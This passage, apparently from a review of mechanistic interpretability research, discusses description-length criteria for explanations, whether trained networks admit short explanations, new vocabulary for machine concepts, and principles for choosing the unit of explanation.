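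Both APD and singular learning theory favour simple descriptions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn this preference into a general standard using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. It distinguishes a model's syntax (its parts and how they connect) from its semantics (the functions those parts compute). An explanation of a part based on its place in the model's structure has to agree with one based on the function it computes. For example, if the first explanation labels a part "detects repeated names", the second must give it the same label.

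Many explanations pass this test, so Gauderis and colleagues score them by the number of bits needed to communicate the model's behaviour:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term measures complexity, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors. Suppose a part computes the last digit of a sum from two digits. Listing the answers to all 100 pairs takes about 332 bits. If the rule "add the digits and drop the tens" takes 60 bits and each exception takes 10, the rule is shorter than the list if there are at most 27 exceptions. With more exceptions, a lookup table is the better description because it is shorter.

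In practice, Gauderis and colleagues look for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a set limit. The limit applies to each part separately, so a circuit can't pass just because its final output is right. Small errors can still build up if the limit is above zero. If each of ten successive parts makes its output 5% too large, the final output is 63% too large.

Researchers can also use the framework to rearrange a model into simpler parts without changing what it computes, as in the step from network B to network A. Gauderis and colleagues regard several existing methods as special cases of this kind of rearrangement. Complexity is hard to measure because the length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows. They use the complexity of the diagram as a substitute and derive conditions under which a shorter diagram guarantees a shorter explanation for people.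 Bushnaq and colleagues identify a similar gap in their own method. It keeps the list of weights used on an input short, but those few weights can still take part in a complicated computation.

### Whether a short explanation must exist

Most functions have no short description. There are $2^{1024}$ ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, but fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions of at most 100 bits, so almost all of these functions need a longer description. Trained networks aren't random functions and may still have short descriptions, but interpretability needs some further assumption to expect that they do.

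In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the important ones, given enough effort and good tools. They regard it as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability. One reason to believe it is that networks generalise to new inputs, which they could hardly do by memorising answers. But a network can generalise by combining thousands of small regularities, as language models may do when they add, and a person might not be able to use even an accurate list of them.

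Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject this optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that modern models are complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte of weights into something a person can grasp. They also think years of research have produced too little, and recommend working from the top down, starting with a model's overall representations and behaviour.

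A model's size is a convincing argument against a short explanation of the whole model. A model that can name thousands of capitals must store thousands of associations, because no rule derives Austin from Texas, and any complete account has to include them. The argument is much weaker against short explanations of single operations, such as an induction head's matching and copying. It is uncertain how much of a model's behaviour consists of such operations. Simon and colleagues list a related open question: whether deep learning implicitly minimises some kind of complexity and, if so, whether sparse features and circuits result from it.

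### New words for machine concepts

A short explanation can still be hard to understand if it relies on a concept that people don't have. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide up the world differently, so researchers should invent new words. Some would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others human concepts that people want to teach machines. Each word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

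In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Defining a new word shortens the total description if the word is reused enough. If a concept takes 200 bits to describe and appears in 50 explanations, describing it in full each time takes 10,000 bits. Defining it once and then using a 10-bit name takes 700. But the saving is real only if the reader learns the definition. In the demonstration, researchers chose familiar concepts and the model learned the words. Teaching people an unfamiliar machine concept is harder, and people can use a word to control a model without knowing what happens inside it. The trained vector may also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, as trained edits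 at randomly chosen heads can.

### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Neurons, parameter pieces, stages of training and new words all compete to be the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues think that researchers too often take the unit from whatever method they happen to use. They propose five principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism, together with a general warning that every result depends on how it was measured. VPD's account of attention to recent tokens is a good test case:

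1. *Treat the unit as a hypothesis.* The rival units here are the single head that attends most to the previous token and the pair of query and key pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues compared them and found the pair's influence in several heads, which favours the pair.
2. *Distinguish information that is present from information that is used.* VPD does this well, because it measures both how strongly a piece responds to an activation and whether the output depends on it. The second measure is itself a neural network's prediction, so it can be wrong.
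3. *Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role.* If the pair directs attention to recent tokens, its influence should be strongest at short distances, and removing the query piece should reduce attention there. Both predictions were correct.
4. *Find out how the roles fit together.* The account shows how the two pieces interact to produce attention scores. But the graphs that link pieces across the model record how much one influences another, without giving the function that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they therefore haven't explained the full computation.
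5. *Look for what stays the same, and then reconsider the unit.* VPD used a similar number of pieces when the researchers gave it more to work with, which is encouraging, but a stable number doesn't guarantee the same pieces. A stronger test would be to train new networks from different random starting points and decompose each one. If they all attend to recent tokens but divide the work between different pieces, then the operation is a better unit than the pair.
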